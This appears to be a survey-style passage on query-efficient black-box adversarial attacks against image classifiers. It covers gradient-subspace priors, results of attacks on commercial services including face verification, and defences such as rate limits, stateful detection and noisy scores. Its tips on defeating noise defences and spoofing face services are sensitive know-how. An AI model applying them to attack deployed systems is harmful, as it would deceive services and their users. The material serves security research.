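An attacker can compute gradients on a public network without querying the target. If the two networks are sensitive to changes in the same directions, those gradients should show where to search. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) notes that many query-saving attacks depend on such similarity between networks or on extra training.

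*QEBA* tested the idea in 2020 by computing gradients on five public networks for 280,000 pictures and keeping the 9,408 leading principal components. It compared the subspace they span with two generic subspaces of the same size, one of smoothly enlarged patterns and one of low frequencies. It used HopSkipJump, a label-only attack that estimates the gradient at the decision boundary, as the baseline.

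| Share of 50 ImageNet pairs solved | HopSkipJump | Smooth patterns | Low frequencies | Learned components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 length 12.3, 5,000 queries | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| ℓ2 length 3.9, 20,000 queries | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

All three subspaces helped, but the learned one did no better than patterns that anyone can generate without another network. The paper suggests that 280,000 pictures may have been too few to learn it well.

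In their April 2026 low-rank study, Liu and colleagues replaced principal components with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They computed gradients on DenseNet-121 for about 9,000 auxiliary pictures, emphasised the parts that explanation tools marked as important, and trained the autoencoder to compress these gradients. The autoencoder's second half then turned short random codes into search directions for existing attacks.

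The targets were a vision transformer and an EfficientNet for ImageNet, a ResNet-50 for bird species and a ResNet-34 for car models, with 100 test pictures each. The table gives median ℓ2 lengths for three label-only attacks, first in their ordinary form and then with the learned directions.

| Target | HopSkipJump | Sign-Opt | RamBoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 1.63 → 1.07 | 5.57 → 1.71 | 1.88 → 1.10 |
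| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 2.05 → 1.40 | 5.32 → 2.46 | 2.05 → 1.32 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 2.64 → 0.82 | 3.05 → 0.55 | 2.53 → 1.04 |
| ResNet-34, cars | 2.94 → 2.51 | 3.09 → 2.23 | 2.73 → 1.79 |

A score-based attack called Bandits improved too, from 11.18 to 2.73 on birds and from 10.55 to 4.00 on ImageNet.

The main reported query saving is for HopSkipJump on the bird network. Lowering accuracy to 66% at an ℓ2 limit of 2 took about 10,000 queries with the ordinary attack and fewer than 1,000 with the learned directions. This comparison favours the new method because birds were its easiest target and 66% is where the ordinary attack ended up, so that attack was probably making little progress by then. The saving on cars is likely to be much smaller.

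An attacker needs little knowledge of the target's training data, because the auxiliary pictures don't have to resemble it. Against a bird network trained from scratch, the ordinary attack needed changes with a median length of 1.81. Directions learned from ImageNet pictures reduced the median to about 0.6, or to 0.72 with only 1,000 pictures. Directions learned from photographs of faces reduced it to about 0.76.

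It is less clear that the method works by finding a shared linear subspace. When Liu and colleagues used principal components of the same gradients, the attack did no better than the ordinary attack. But they kept 9,024 components from 9,000 pictures. If each picture supplied one gradient, those components covered every direction in the sample. Some of the autoencoder's advantage may also come from smoothness, because it builds its directions by enlarging a small grid. Liu and colleagues report no comparison with low-frequency search.

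HopSkipJump was also used to attack four defended networks. The change to each image was limited to an ℓ2 norm of 2 for the bird classifiers and an ℓ∞ norm of 4/255 for the ImageNet classifiers.

| Defended network | Accuracy, ordinary attack | Accuracy, learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, TRADES | 74% | 24% |
| Birds, defensive distillation | 57% | 28% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 58% | 47% |
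| ImageNet, adversarially trained Wide ResNet | 76% | 59% |

The TRADES network in the first row shows a large gain, but it was probably not very robust. Liu and colleagues trained it themselves with a limit of 5, yet the learned directions fooled it at a median length of 0.88, almost the same as for the undefended bird network. The two ImageNet networks are a better test because they came from other teams. The learned directions helped there too, but much less.

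### Tests on commercial services

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) used transfer to attack Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose network and training data were unknown to the attackers. They built perturbations that fooled several public networks at once, which required no queries to Clarifai. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues put the success rate at 18% for attacks aimed at a chosen class.

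In 2018 Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues made Google Cloud Vision label a picture of skiers "dog", using only the partial list of scores that the service returned. They allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value, twice their usual limit, and published only this example, without a query count. The same year, Guo, Frank and Weinberger changed the service's top label for a picture of a dog from "dog breed" to "close-up", using only the label and no scores. The perturbation was already fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries, which would have cost $1.50 at the price quoted in the SimBA paper.

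The SimBA paper reports the largest of these query-based tests, on 50 pictures in 2019. Within 5,000 calls per picture, the attack removed all three of Google's original top labels from about 70% of the pictures, compared with 25% for the low-frequency boundary attack. At $1.50 per 1,000 calls, the SimBA attack cost at most $7.50 per picture and $375 for the whole test, whereas some earlier methods could have cost $150 per picture.

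In 2020, *QEBA* attacked two face services, trying to make Face++ accept a picture of one person as another and to hide a face from Microsoft Azure's detector. On Face++, HopSkipJump still left visible traces of the starting picture after more than 6,000 queries, while the subspace versions produced smaller and smoother changes. Each test used a single pair of pictures. The services accept only whole-number pixel values, which can distort very small test changes, so the attack had to round each change itself before using it in its estimate.

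In these tests, black-box attacks worked on real services at modest prices, but the newest test is six years old, and the companies may since have changed their networks, prices and monitoring. Liu and colleagues, Tariolle and Yger, and Xu and colleagues all report results on research networks, so their savings are a poor guide to what an attack on a commercial service would cost today.

### What raises the cost in practice

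Prices and rate limits mostly hinder attacks that need many queries. In 2018 Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median NES attack would have cost about $22 with scores and $6,500 with labels only. At one query per second, the attack with scores would take about three hours and the one with labels only about a month, but SimBA's median of 582 queries would take less than ten minutes. A limit strict enough to stop SimBA could also inconvenience ordinary customers, and an attacker with several accounts could split the queries among them.

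Hiding the scores makes attacks harder, but less so than in 2018. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still describes score-based attacks as generally stronger than label-only ones, but label-only attacks now often need thousands of queries instead of millions, at least when the attacker accepts any wrong class or a fairly large perturbation. Many applications hide the scores anyway. *QEBA* gives the example of a face login, where the user learns only whether it succeeded.

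A service can also look for query-based attacks, since most of them submit hundreds or thousands of near-copies of one picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed using the history of queries to catch them. Such detection can't flag a transferred perturbation that arrives as a single picture, and *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) concluded that it did not yet secure classifiers against query-based attacks either.

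*A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes other defences, which alter the output probabilities and made attacks based on gradient estimates less effective. If the alteration is fresh random noise, an attacker can average it out by repeating queries. When the noise is ten times as large as the change in score, about 100 repetitions reduce it to the size of that change. The attacker can lower this number by testing the few directions to which the classifier is most sensitive, since a direction with twice the typical slope needs only a quarter as many repetitions. Averaging fails if the service always adds the same noise to the same picture, although the attacker can still vary the picture slightly.

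Two proposals from 2026 specifically target score-based attacks. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* aims to make attacks take more steps, and *Dashed Line Defense* is meant to withstand attackers who adapt to it. A defence that changes only the reported scores does not move the decision boundary, so it does not protect against transferred perturbations.

Altering the picture before classifying it stops some attacks but not others. Guo, Frank and Weinberger tested JPEG compression and a reduction to eight brightness levels per colour. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either defence. The low-frequency version succeeded against both, reaching an average squared error of about 0.001 (an ℓ2 length of 12.3) after 30,000 queries, even though the attacker did not know which defence was in use. Both defences mainly disrupt fine detail, so smooth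 perturbations largely survive them.
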